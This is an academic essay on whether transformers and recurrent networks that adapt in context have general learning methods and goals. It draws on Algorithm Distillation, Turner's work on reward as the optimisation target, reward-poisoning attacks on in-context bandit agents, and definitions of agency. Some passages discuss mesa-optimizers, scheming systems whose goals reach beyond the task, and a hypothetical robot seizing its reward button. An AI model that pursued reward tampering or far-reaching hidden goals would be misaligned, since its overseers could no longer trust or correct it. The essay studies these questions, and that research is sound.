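Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argued that some tasks require the policy to learn. A training algorithm can change the policy's weights only after the policy has acted and received its reward. Suppose that acting well at some step requires a certain operation $f$ on what the policy has seen, such as working out which arm is better. The training algorithm cannot perform $f$ in time, so the policy has to perform it. If $f$ is a form of learning, a policy that acts well must learn during the episode.

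Another participant questioned whether $f$ could ever be learning, a word he reserved for lasting change. He argued that a single action leaves no time for such change, and that by the next step the training algorithm could have updated the weights. Hubinger replied that a language model has to learn from the prompt what a person is trying to do in order to predict what that person will write next. The other participant agreed that this is learning in the everyday sense, but he did not see that it requires an inner reinforcement learning algorithm. Hubinger had used "learning" loosely on purpose. His argument shows that the network must do whatever processing the task requires, and for the bandit a running count is enough.

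The writer Gwern explains in a comment why that processing may be narrow. Dactyl, a system for controlling a robot hand, used a general training algorithm to produce a network that adapts to many possible hands within a few attempts. The network adapts far faster than the algorithm that trained it because it is specialised, but it would be useless for a video game, which the algorithm could also learn. It can therefore have a real method of adapting that works only within one family of tasks.

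Lee Sharkey's post for Conjecture uses its four conditions to explain how ordinary training could lead to such networks. Observations that correlate with reward let an agent represent whether it is getting closer to something valuable. If it can also observe the effects of its actions, it can work out whether they helped, which requires representing what is valuable in the current task. Memory lets it refine these estimates over time. A distribution of tasks makes these abilities worthwhile, since a fixed sequence of actions would be enough for a single unvarying task. Even an agent without internal memory can store information by changing its surroundings, and randomness in an agent's own actions is enough to vary the situations it must handle.

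Sharkey's conditions describe what makes tracking the current task possible and useful. They give a reason to expect adapting agents almost everywhere, but they don't show that those agents have a general method of learning, because a conditional model also tracks the current task.

### Algorithm Distillation as a test case

Algorithm Distillation, published by Laskin and colleagues in 2022, at first seemed to be a clear example of a general method. They described the network as having learned the "improvement operator" of the algorithm whose records it had imitated. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, wrote that he was "quite unimpressed" after a closer look, although he had first been shocked, and many people he knew had reacted strongly, because the paper seemed to provide strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer.

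For Dark Room and a harder variant, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories from the original algorithm. Early in a history the agent wanders aimlessly, and later it takes direct routes to the goal. They trained the transformer on stretches of these histories long enough to cover several episodes. At test time its input held only the most recent steps. It learned new tasks in fewer steps than the original algorithm, although its final scores were slightly lower.

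The harder variant, Dark Key-to-Door, has an invisible key and an invisible door, so there are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ possible tasks. The network came close to the best possible score on combinations of key and door locations, most of which it had not seen in training. Networks trained on 18 tasks or fewer showed no in-context learning on test tasks, those trained on 37 to 151 showed some, and the best were trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

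For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained an otherwise identical transformer on expert episodes only. Its training contexts had the same length and the same rewards, but they didn't show an agent improving. In Dark Room its score stayed flat or fell. They also filled both models' contexts with episodes from partway through a learning history. The expert-trained model improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of those episodes, while the Algorithm Distillation model kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

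Marks objected that the tasks are too simple and too alike to support the conclusion. The 81 possible Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, and one rewarded episode reveals it. A network could succeed with a single heuristic: go to where an earlier episode ended in reward, or move more or less at random if none did. He suspected that the real network did roughly this, and perhaps also tended to act incompetently when the recent episodes looked incompetent.

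The heuristic needs a small change, because a Dark Room episode runs for 20 steps even if the agent crosses the goal and walks on. The agent should return to the square where it received the reward, rather than where the episode ended. With that change, it plays perfectly after one success. The farthest corner is eight moves from the centre, and the average reward over all 81 goals is about 16.5 out of a possible 20, the most an agent could earn even if it knew the goal in advance. No general learning algorithm could do better after that first success, so a high final score is not evidence against Marks's explanation.

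The gradual rise in the published scores is also compatible with a conditional model. The curves average 100 runs, so they would rise smoothly even if each run jumped from failure to success at a different time. The need for varied training tasks is compatible with both explanations. A network needs variety to learn a general algorithm, but it also needs variety to learn that reward marks the target on any square, rather than memorising a few squares.

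Marks also pointed to the limited context. Laskin and colleagues found that the network needed two to four episodes in its input to learn nearly optimally. Older experience drops out of the input, so even after thousands of steps the network uses only the last few episodes. Those are enough when one success reveals the answer, but in a large environment with many chance events, an agent would have to combine evidence over a much longer period. Long contexts still require a lot of computation, and *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) tries to reduce it by repeatedly compressing past experience into a memory of fixed size.

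The expert-trained model's failure seems to support a learned algorithm, since its training lacked only the process of improvement. Laskin and colleagues explain that the model had never seen exploration, which it needed to find the goal. Marks agreed, but he thought the heuristic could explain the contrast just as well. In the expert data every episode ends in reward, so a model can't learn from it to act differently after a failed episode. He guessed that it picks a goal position familiar from training and keeps walking there, whether or not reward follows. The other model has seen both failure and success. When it has found nothing, it can imitate a beginner's wandering, which will eventually bring it to the goal. The test with partly trained episodes fits his account, since a model that has only learned to repeat the behaviour in its context would stay at about the same level.

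Another experiment by Laskin and colleagues is harder to explain as memory for places. They trained a network on a ten-armed bandit in which the reward was mostly under odd-numbered arms, then tested it with the reward mostly under even-numbered ones. It did nearly as well as the standard algorithm it had imitated, so it had not simply learned to prefer odd arms. But even-numbered arms had sometimes given rewards in training, and a rule of trying arms and returning to those that give rewards would work in both cases.

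Marks said he would change his mind if a network trained only on Dark Room could learn in context to do something substantially different, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. He would take that as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer with a reasonably general reinforcement learning algorithm. The Dark Key-to-Door result does not meet this test, because the network had trained on the same kind of task. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Algorithm Distillation's ability to generalise to unseen tasks remained limited even after researchers extended it to several domains.

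### From conditional model to absence of a goal

The Dark Room evidence therefore gives no good reason to think the network has a general method of learning. Marks's heuristic explains the results more simply, although nobody has shown that the network uses it. If the network does use it, the network is a conditional model. A sceptic who concludes that it therefore has no goal needs a further premise, such as that only a general learner can have goals.

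The premise that pursuing a goal requires learning a new skill is hard to defend. A delivery driver who knows every street in town may learn only an address each morning. The driver has just located one of many familiar tasks, yet clearly has a destination. Similarly, a network that already contains routes to all 81 squares could still aim for the one where the reward appeared.

A sceptic might instead require that a system with a goal compare possible actions and choose among them by some standard. Demski calls this kind of optimisation selection and distinguishes it from control, which includes thermostats and guided missiles. A controller moves toward a target at each moment without trying out alternatives. Marks's heuristic is a controller, and the rewarded square corresponds to the thermostat's set temperature. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) supports this view of other transformers that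 adapt in grid worlds. Their stored memories contain information about position and the direction of the goal, and the networks appear to use this spatial information to choose their moves.

If goals require selection, the heuristic has no goal because it compares no alternatives. Its narrowness is irrelevant, since a far more general learner that updated its behaviour by a fixed rule, without comparing alternatives, would also fail this requirement. If control is enough for a goal, the Dark Room network can have one even though it only ever locates tasks it already knows.

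## Where an adapting agent's objective lies

If control is enough for having a goal, the Dark Room network has one, and we should be able to identify it. The goal could be a representation inside the network, such as a record in its activations of the square where reward last appeared. It could also be the reward signal, the number the network receives as an input at every step, or the meta-objective $J(\theta)$, the score meta-training used to select the weights.

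We can distinguish these possibilities by asking what someone would have to change to send the agent somewhere else. Suppose the network has found reward in the top-left corner and returns there every episode. If it relies on a record of that location, an experimenter who overwrote the record with the bottom-right corner should see the network go there, at least until the lack of reward changed its behavior. Moving the reward itself would work more slowly, because the network would first return to the old corner and find nothing. Rewriting the formula for $J(\theta)$ in the old training code would do nothing unless someone trained the network again.

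The three candidates explain different things. The internal record explains why the network is turning left now, and the reward signal explains why the record contains that corner. Only the meta-objective explains why the network returns to places where it found reward instead of avoiding them. The reward hypothesis, which treats every goal as the maximisation of a reward signal, makes these explanations easy to confuse. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

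### A constant aim and a changing target

The network's destination changes from room to room, but it always turns rewards into a destination in the same way. This constant part is a higher-order aim, which we might state as "make this input high". The corner is the task target that this aim produces in one particular room.

*Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws nearly the same distinction. A success metric is a quantity an agent uses to represent how valuable a state is, and target states are the states the agent acts to bring about. For example, eating an ice cream is a target state, and the value conveyed by the resulting reward signal in the brain is a success metric. Agents typically acquire their target states by optimising for the metric.

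The post also claims that an agent's basic target states stop changing when training ends, and that the agent only acts on them afterward. This fits a network that has learned a single game, but not the Dark Room network, which acquires a new target in every room while its weights stay frozen.

Exploration is weak evidence that a network represents an aim of getting reward. According to the post, a continually learning agent must be optimising for reward, because otherwise we could not explain how it weighs a known payoff against the value of new information. Adapting networks face the same trade-off, so the argument seems to apply to them too. However, an agent can explore without weighing anything. Wichers's rule explores by picking at random, and Lee and colleagues' transformer explored even though training did not reward it for exploring.

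"Make this input high" may also be the wrong description of the constant part. The bandit agent that received an inverted reward signal in training settled on the arm that delivered 0s. In Dark Room, "make the input high", "return to where the input was high" and "stand on the square the designers chose" all describe the same behaviour.

### Reward as what shapes an agent and as what it seeks

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued against assuming that an agent trained on reward will seek reward. In his account, reward changes the network by strengthening the computations that led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the button press strengthens its rubbish-clearing routines. If the robot later works out what the button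 does, it has no obvious reason to seize it. Nothing has reinforced an interest in the button, and pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers the reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. He denies that selecting for high reward is enough to produce such an agent. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. By the same reasoning, we can't infer that a network aims at $J(\theta)$ just because its weights were selected using $J(\theta)$.

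Adapting agents are a harder case for Turner's other claim, that trained agents will not primarily value the reward signal. The rubbish robot can do its job without observing the button, but the recurrent agents of Wang and colleagues need the reward input to do theirs. Across many rooms, no particular square consistently goes with reward, and the only part of the input that always does is the reward number itself. Turner grants that when an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, all of them may reinforce reward-focused thinking, while only its own task reinforces each task-specific habit. But he adds that such training selects just as strongly for the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one motive that could produce them. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy according to reward without using a model of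 the environment.

Turner's test wouldn't work in Dark Room, because the goal square is invisible and only its reward distinguishes it from other squares, so the goal can't be separated from the reward. The test needs a room where some other feature also marks the goal. For example, if the reward were always under a red lamp during meta-training, an experimenter could later separate the two and see which one the network went to.

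### The argument that meta-training fixes the objective

Someone who thinks that an adapting agent merely runs its learned rule might argue as follows.

1. Meta-training determines how the agent responds to the reward signal.
2. The agent cannot revise that response.
3. An aim that an agent cannot revise is not its own.

The conclusion is that the higher-order aim isn't the agent's own. The task targets would not be either, since the agent has them only because of that aim.

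Experiments directly support the claim that meta-training determines the response. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) studied what happens when an attacker falsifies the rewards that an adapting agent sees. They used the kind of transformer that Lee and colleagues introduced, on bandit tasks with five arms. Each arm had a mean reward between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3.

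The agent made 500 pulls. On each pull, it had a 40% chance of seeing a reward chosen by the attacker instead of the true one. The attacker knew the true reward and learned how much to add to or subtract from each arm's rewards so that the agent would earn as little as possible. It received a penalty for changes beyond a set budget.

Sasnauskas and colleagues measured performance by regret, the shortfall from the best arm, which in terms of the arms' averages is

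$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{500} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the true average payment of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled at step $t$. The false rewards don't enter the calculation. For scale, the best of five such arms pays 5/6 on average and a random arm pays 1/2, so an agent that pulled at random would have a regret of about 167.

One model received only the ordinary training. A second was also trained to predict the truly best arm after seeing corrupted rewards. An oracle that knew the task supplied the correct answers. The attackers kept learning during this additional training, so the model had to cope with improving attacks.

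Without an attack, the ordinary model's regret was 11.5 and the adversarially trained model's was 13.0. Against the attacker trained on the ordinary model, the ordinary model's regret rose to 59.4, the adversarially trained model's to 24.8, and Thompson sampling's was 97.7. Adversarial training also helped against attackers trained on other algorithms, keeping regret between about 24 and 30.

An agent can work out an arm's true average despite such an attack. Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.9 and the attacker subtracts 2 whenever it can, which is about 40% of the time. The average reward the agent sees is then $0.9 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.1$, so an agent that compares averages will abandon the arm. But the individual rewards fall into two groups, about 60% near 0.9 and the rest near −1.1. An agent familiar with such attacks can treat the larger group as genuine. It can also rule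 out −1.1 as the true average, because no arm in the training tasks has an average below 0.

In Bayesian terms, the two models need different assumptions about how an arm with true average $\mu$ produces an observed reward $r$. The ordinary model should assume

$$p(r \mid \mu) = \mathcal{N}(r;\, \mu,\, 0.3^2),$$

a bell curve centred on $\mu$. If the attacker shifts that arm's rewards by $\phi$, the right assumption is

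$$p(r \mid \mu, \phi) = 0.6\,\mathcal{N}(r;\, \mu,\, 0.3^2) + 0.4\,\mathcal{N}(r;\, \mu + \phi,\, 0.3^2),$$

and the agent has to infer $\phi$ along with $\mu$. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that their model does something of this kind, choosing actions by a "corrected" posterior that allows for corruption. They leave a full theoretical account to later work and did not look for this calculation inside the network.

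One reading of the experiment is that training determines how the agent interprets the reward signal. The two models had the same architecture and initial training, but the ordinary one treats a very low reward as evidence that the arm is bad, while the other has learned to treat it as a possible sign of interference. The oracle's answers also mattered. When 30% of them named the second-best arm, regret under the same attack rose from 24.8 to 41.9.

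But an agent with a stable goal would also discount a misleading signal. A dieter who learns that the bathroom scales are faulty stops trusting them but still wants to lose weight. On this reading, both models aim at the arm with the highest true value, and one has more information about how the evidence can mislead. *Two notions of a goal* supports this reading by treating reward signals as evidence of value, much as depth perception signals are evidence of distance.

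If the adversarially trained model has a goal, that goal is probably not to make the reward input high. To keep its regret so low, the model must often have chosen an arm with lower observed rewards than the others. It therefore comes close to passing Turner's test for an agent that does not optimise reward, although it never had to choose knowingly between true reward and a high reward signal.

The model's failures fit the first reading better. When the attack added random amounts to the arms' rewards, the additional training brought no benefit (a regret of 38.7, against 37.2 for the ordinary model). Sasnauskas and colleagues also built an attacker that adjusted to the agent's behaviour during the 500 pulls. Against it, the model trained on simpler attacks had a regret of 88.1 and the ordinary model 97.9, a difference well within the margin of error. A model trained against adjusting attackers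 had a regret of 37.1. The models therefore acquired defences against particular kinds of corruption, with some transfer to similar ones. People with stable goals also fall for unfamiliar tricks, so this does not refute the second reading. Still, attributing a stable goal to the model would not have helped us predict which attacks it could withstand, whereas knowing its training would have helped a good deal.

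### Training also sets the horizon

"Make this input high" leaves out how far ahead the agent should look. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5. In 30% of tasks the other arm pays 1 every time, in the rest it pays nothing, and the agent can't tell beforehand which kind of task it is in. Over $T$ pulls, the safe arm earns $0.5T$. An agent that tries the risky arm first, and goes back to the safe one if it gets nothing, earns on average

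$$0.3T + 0.7 \times 0.5\,(T-1) = 0.65T - 0.35.$$

With one or two pulls, the safe arm is better. With three or more, trying the risky arm first is better, although this lowers the expected reward on the first pull from 0.5 to 0.3.

A network meta-trained on total reward over two pulls should therefore never pull the risky arm, while one meta-trained on the total over three pulls should pull it first. Both networks have the same arms and reward signal, and neither needs an input that states the horizon. If each pull is a separate episode, the setup is like that of Duan and colleagues' maze agents, whose training score covered several episodes.

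Suppose the network trained on two pulls then gets 1,000 pulls in one task. If it continues as it did in training, it will take 0.5 every time and forgo about 150 in expected reward. Anyone who says it aims to get as much reward as possible must explain why it never tries the other arm. The simplest explanation is that its aim, if it has one, covers only two pulls. Arguments about scheming concern systems whose goals extend well beyond the current task, and here the meta-objective determines how far any goal extends.

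### Whether the agent can revise its response

With frozen weights, the agent's mapping from whole histories to actions never changes, so in that sense it cannot revise its response to reward. But its response to a particular reward does change with the history. After several suspicious rewards, the adversarially trained model can treat another reward of −1.1 as interference, when earlier it might have counted that reward against the arm. We could also train a network on tasks in which the meaning of the reward signal flips halfway through, so that it learns to detect the flip and reverse its response.

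Someone who holds the argument will correctly answer that the rule for detecting the flip also came from training. But the same answer applies to any agent. An agent always revises things by some standard or procedure, and it needs another one to revise that. An agent would have to revise its standards endlessly to avoid the objection that its choices depend on something it did not choose.

Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, has worked out what an agent that selects its own goals might look like. The agent in Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, chooses a goal state $g$ and then gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it. Let $V_g(s)$ be the discounted future reward that the agent would really get by pursuing $g$ from state $s$, and $\hat{V}_g(s)$ its current estimate. It prefers goals with a high expected prediction error,

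$$U_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t\right] = V_g(s) - \hat{V}_g(s),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later steps and $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$, defined as the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the present state. Nearly all the estimates cancel in the sum, because the amount added at one step is subtracted at the next, and only the first estimate remains. (The agent has to hold its estimates steady, or nearly so, while it makes this calculation.)

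Suppose an agent estimates the value of reaching the exit of an unfamiliar maze at 0.3, when the true value is 0.9. It also knows a door whose value it correctly estimates at 0.95. An agent that maximised value would go to the door. Gershman's agent picks the maze, where $U$ is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, provided that it can anticipate the pleasant surprise. Once it has learned the way out, its estimate is correct and $U$ drops to zero, so it no longer has a reason to seek the exit and looks for another goal. Gershman also describes a version that combines value with surprise, so that an agent with nothing left to learn would still prefer better outcomes.

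Gershman's agent chooses which state will count as rewarding, whereas in Dark Room the designers choose where the reward appears. Yet the agent chooses by a function that it did not select and cannot replace. Gershman points out that we can rewrite any such two-level agent as an ordinary agent with a single fixed reward function by including its internal condition in the description of the state. For example, a model-builder can treat hunger as part of the animal or as part of the environment the animal responds to, with no difference in behaviour. Whether an agent is given a goal or chooses one therefore depends partly on where we draw the agent's boundary.

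There is also a reason to keep some part of an agent fixed. Gershman asks what would prevent an agent with full control over its own rewards from declaring every state infinitely rewarding and staying in perpetual bliss. Having revised its aims without restriction, such an agent would no longer have any reason to do one thing rather than another.

### Human and animal drives

The claim that an agent's aim is its own only if the agent can revise it conflicts with how we describe animals. A thirsty antelope did not choose to find thirst unpleasant and, as far as we know, cannot choose otherwise. Natural selection produced this response long before the antelope was born. We still say that the antelope is trying to reach the water, and that this aim is its own rather than natural selection's.

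Human beings have more freedom in how they respond to their drives. A person on hunger strike refuses food, and a smoker may detest the craving for cigarettes. Such people resist a drive for the sake of something else they care about, though the drive usually remains. What a reward is worth to us can also change through a process we neither choose nor design. As Gershman notes, a food we initially want becomes less pleasant as we go on eating it. *Two notions of a goal* adds that people are born with only a few target states, such as suckling, and have to learn the rest from feedback. Much of human motivation may therefore combine inherited responses to reward with learned targets, as in the adapting agent.

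A defender could weaken the requirement so that an agent only has to be able to criticise any one of its aims in light of the rest, without a single standard above all the others. Many adults can do this, at least some of the time. The Dark Room network almost certainly can't, because it has a single higher-order aim and nothing to criticise it with. The weaker requirement seems reasonable, perhaps as an account of autonomy or of being answerable for one's aims. But as an account of having a goal, it still excludes the antelope and very probably infants.

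Where a goal came from, what its content is, and whether the agent can change it are separate questions whose answers vary independently. Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating them as one question.

| Goal | Origin | Content | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty antelope's aim | Natural selection | Water | No |
| Dark Room network's higher-order aim | Meta-training | Returning to where reward appeared, or something similar | No |
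| Dark Room network's task target | Reward in the present room | One particular square | Yes, within the limits of its learned rule |
| Goal chosen by Gershman's agent | The agent's selection by a fixed function | For example, the exit of a maze | Yes, by the same function |

Turner's example of natural selection shows that a goal's origin does not determine its content, since a process that selects for fitness can produce an animal that wants water. Neither origin nor content determines whether the agent can change the goal. If a goal is a system's own when the system's internal organisation determines what it aims at, then a goal it inherited and cannot change can still be its own. The bandit agent from the inverted-signal example would keep choosing the worse arm after the signal returned to normal, although the score that had shaped it favoured the better arm. No trainer wanted that result,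 and nothing in the new situation gave a reason for it. If we credit the agent with a goal here, we can hardly attribute that goal to the meta-objective.

The higher-order aim may be only the way all the network's weights together turn rewards into actions, rather than a separate part of the network. If so, no experimenter could remove it and insert another.

### Which learning counts

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a different reason for caring about an agent's history. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that the meaning of an internal state can explain behaviour only if the individual's own learning gave the state its causal role. His argument relies on a distinction between triggering causes and structuring causes. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines a structuring cause as an event that causes a triggering cause to produce its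 effect. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of the thermostat in his house. The triggering cause is the temperature falling below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes the thermostat turn on the heater. The structuring cause is the earlier wiring work, which is why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine.

Dretske placed reasons among the structuring causes. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) gives the example of a bird whose visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some pellets, finds them good to eat, and forms a connection from that state to pecking. It forms the connection partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. From then on, according to Dretske, the state represents red pellets, and this helps to explain the pecking. He takes a desire for a result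 to be the tendency to form such connections when a movement produces that result. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have an internal state that tracks the season, but it has no reasons in this sense because it did not learn to use that state.

Either an adapting network's meta-training or its experience in the present context could count as the relevant learning. Meta-training built the connections that lead from a record of reward to a movement, and it did so because such records went with reward. If meta-training is the structuring cause, a reward in the present room, like the drop in temperature, only triggers a response that was ready beforehand.

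But we can also take the network's observation that it is at the centre of the room as the trigger. In the first episode this observation leads to wandering, but after a reward in the top-left corner it leads to moves up and to the left. The earlier reward explains why the effect changed, so it fits Dretske's description of a structuring cause. Ludwig observes that whether a cause counts as triggering or structuring always depends on which effect and which background conditions we have in mind, and that the person who wired the thermostat, for example, was also a triggering cause of its being wired. So meta-training is the structuring cause of the higher-order aim, and the context is a structuring cause of the task target.

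It is doubtful that the context also amounts to learning of the kind Dretske required. The bird acquires a new connection, whereas the network already has connections that would have given a record of any other square the same control over its moves. The reward only determines which square is recorded. This difference matters more in light of one of Ludwig's objections to Dretske, that a belief produces no single fixed movement, since its effects depend on the person's other beliefs and desires. Similarly, a record of the top-left corner leads to a move left from one square and a move up from another. The record therefore controls the network's moves through a whole pattern of use, which the network acquired in meta-training.

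Meta-training doesn't fit neatly into Dretske's distinction between learning and evolution. It changes the individual network in response to feedback, as learning changes the bird, but it ends before the network enters the room, much as evolution shapes an animal's instincts before its birth. Daniel Dennett asked why the connection had to come from learning instead of from evolution or design. Butlin reports this criticism and finds the easy reply, that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents, true but unsatisfying. He still grants Dretske the requirement that the connection come from learning.

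Butlin counts a system trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen as an agent, because its outputs still result from learning that was sensitive to their later effects. A system that learned the same behaviour by copying correct answers does not qualify, since its training was not sensitive to those effects. By this standard, a recurrent agent that learned to navigate mazes by reinforcement has goals, but the transformers that Sasnauskas and colleagues trained on an oracle's answers do not.

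Ludwig doubts that history can matter in this way. If you learned that someone, perhaps yourself, came into existence five minutes ago, you would still explain that person's actions by citing reasons, even though they had no past in which learning could have given those reasons their role. Ludwig also objects that on Dretske's account, a state gets its meaning, the function of indicating something, only once it already controls the behaviour. The earlier correlation, not the function, therefore explains how the state came to have that control.

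Ludwig's imaginary person has a counterpart among networks. Suppose a programmer types in exactly the weights that meta-training gave to a bandit player. If only meta-training counts as learning, the trained network's internal states represent something and the handwritten network's do not, even though both would pull the same arms after every history. Butlin similarly thinks that a perfect replica of a human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. If adaptation in context also counts as learning, the handwritten network starts to acquire the learning history it lacks with its first few pulls.

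## Adaptation as a criterion of agency

A network whose weights were set by hand has no learning history, but anyone can test what it does when its actions begin to have different results. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

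A network that adapts in context seems to fit this definition well, since it goes to a different square when the reward is on a different square. Yet Kenton and colleagues also hold that a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent. Whether the adapting network counts as an agent depends on what "policy" means.

### How the method finds agents

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

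$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If someone changes $q$ to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

Each ordinary variable in the model, such as the mouse's position, is paired with a mechanism that fixes how the variable depends on its causes. The slip probability is part of the mechanism for position, and the mouse's decision rule is the mechanism for its choice. An experimenter can change a mechanism in every episode, so that the mouse can learn about the change and settle into new behaviour. The experimenter can also change a variable's value in a single episode after the mouse has settled, for instance by placing it on the left-hand square. A mouse that learns only from earlier episodes cannot adapt to a change made this way, so the method looks for adaptation to changed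 mechanisms.

The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and notes which mechanisms respond. The mouse's decision rule responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese's location. To find out what the mouse values for its own sake, the experimenter cuts a variable off from everything it affects. If the mouse's position makes no difference to whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and the mouse still adapts to the cheese's location, so the method classifies getting the cheese as a utility.

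A similar test identifies decisions. If the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up, the cheese's location gives it no reason to go either way, so its rule should stop responding to that location. If the rule still responded, the method would not classify the choice as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism and that an agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one.

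### Thermostats, frozen policies and adapting networks

Suppose a heater starts to cool the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known how the heater worked. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

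They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The trained policy generally is not an agent, because it is frozen and will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

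The reason given for excluding frozen policies does not hold for a network that adapts in context. The bandit counter settles on arm 1 in task A and on arm 2 in task B, where the payoffs are reversed. Once settled, it also keeps choosing the same arm after a single changed outcome. If the counter is at 20 and an experimenter makes one winning pull of arm 1 pay nothing, the counter goes to 19 instead of 21, and the agent pulls arm 1 again.

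Kenton and colleagues do not discuss in-context adaptation, so calling the counter an agent is an inference from their definition. An example in their appendix supports this inference. A bandit algorithm pulls an arm and receives a reward in each of two rounds, and its policy in the second round can depend on the arm and reward from the first. When they merge the rounds into one diagram, the choice of arm is a decision and the reward is a utility. The diagram would be the same whether the algorithm stored what it learned in weights or in activations.

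*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) makes adaptation a condition of what it calls functional agency. A system has functional agency if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. A thermostat does not qualify. A language model adapts to some degree, because it adjusts to the conversation while its parameters stay fixed. The paper ranks this below the adaptation of a robotic gripper that updates its parameters, and below a person's ability to change strategy altogether. Functional agency is autonomy only over means, so a system can have it even when someone else supplies the goal.

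### What counts as the policy

Let $H$ be the network's record of everything before the current episode, and let $o$ be what it has observed during the episode. Its policy for that episode is

$$\pi_H(a \mid o) = \pi_\theta(a \mid H, o).$$

$\pi_H$ changes from one episode to the next as $H$ grows, while $\pi_\theta$, the mapping from whole histories to actions, stays the same for as long as the weights do. If "policy" means $\pi_H$, the network adapts its policy and can be an agent. If it means $\pi_\theta$, the network never adapts it and is no more an agent than the thermostat.

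The formal definitions allow both readings. Kenton and colleagues define a decision rule as a mapping from the information available at a decision to a choice. A modeller who counts $H$ as available information gets the fixed mapping $\pi_\theta$. If the modeller instead treats $H$ as shaping the rule, as Kenton and colleagues do for the bandit algorithm, the result is $\pi_H$.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the definition never specifies what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that the same mouse model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent only in the version that has them.

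Kenton and colleagues accept that their classifications depend on the modeller's choice of variables. In one example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, and the thermometer determines whether readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness. All three models are reasonable for their purposes and contain an agent, whereas the choice between the two readings of "policy" determines whether the adapting network counts as an agent at all.

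The definition cannot require the whole-history reading, because that reading would exclude people. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because humans usually adapt when suitably informed that their actions have new consequences. But informing people only adds to their history. If we describe a person by a single, possibly random, mapping from everything they ever sense to everything they do, new information never changes that mapping. The same is true of a training algorithm, which maps data to policies by a fixed procedure. The definition fits Kenton and colleagues' own classifications only if "policy" means behaviour over a limited period, with earlier experience outside it.

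On this reading, though, we need a principled line between observing the present situation and learning how actions work. Without one, Shah's objection that every policy responds to observations applies again. Even a thermostat behaves differently with a reversed heater. It leaves the heater on indefinitely instead of switching it on and off, but its mapping from temperature to heating stays the same.

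In Dark Room, the break between episodes is a natural dividing line. Once the network has found the reward, its mapping from coordinates to moves changes between episodes. A network that always walks to a visible red lamp would also reach the reward in rooms where the lamp marks the goal. If an experimenter permanently separates the lamp from the reward, the lamp-follower will keep walking to the lamp, while a network that learns from reward can change its destination. The definition counts only the reward-learner as an agent, sensibly, because the lamp-follower's success depends on a link that it does not track. For a system that runs continuously, without episodes, a modeller would have to choose where to draw the line.

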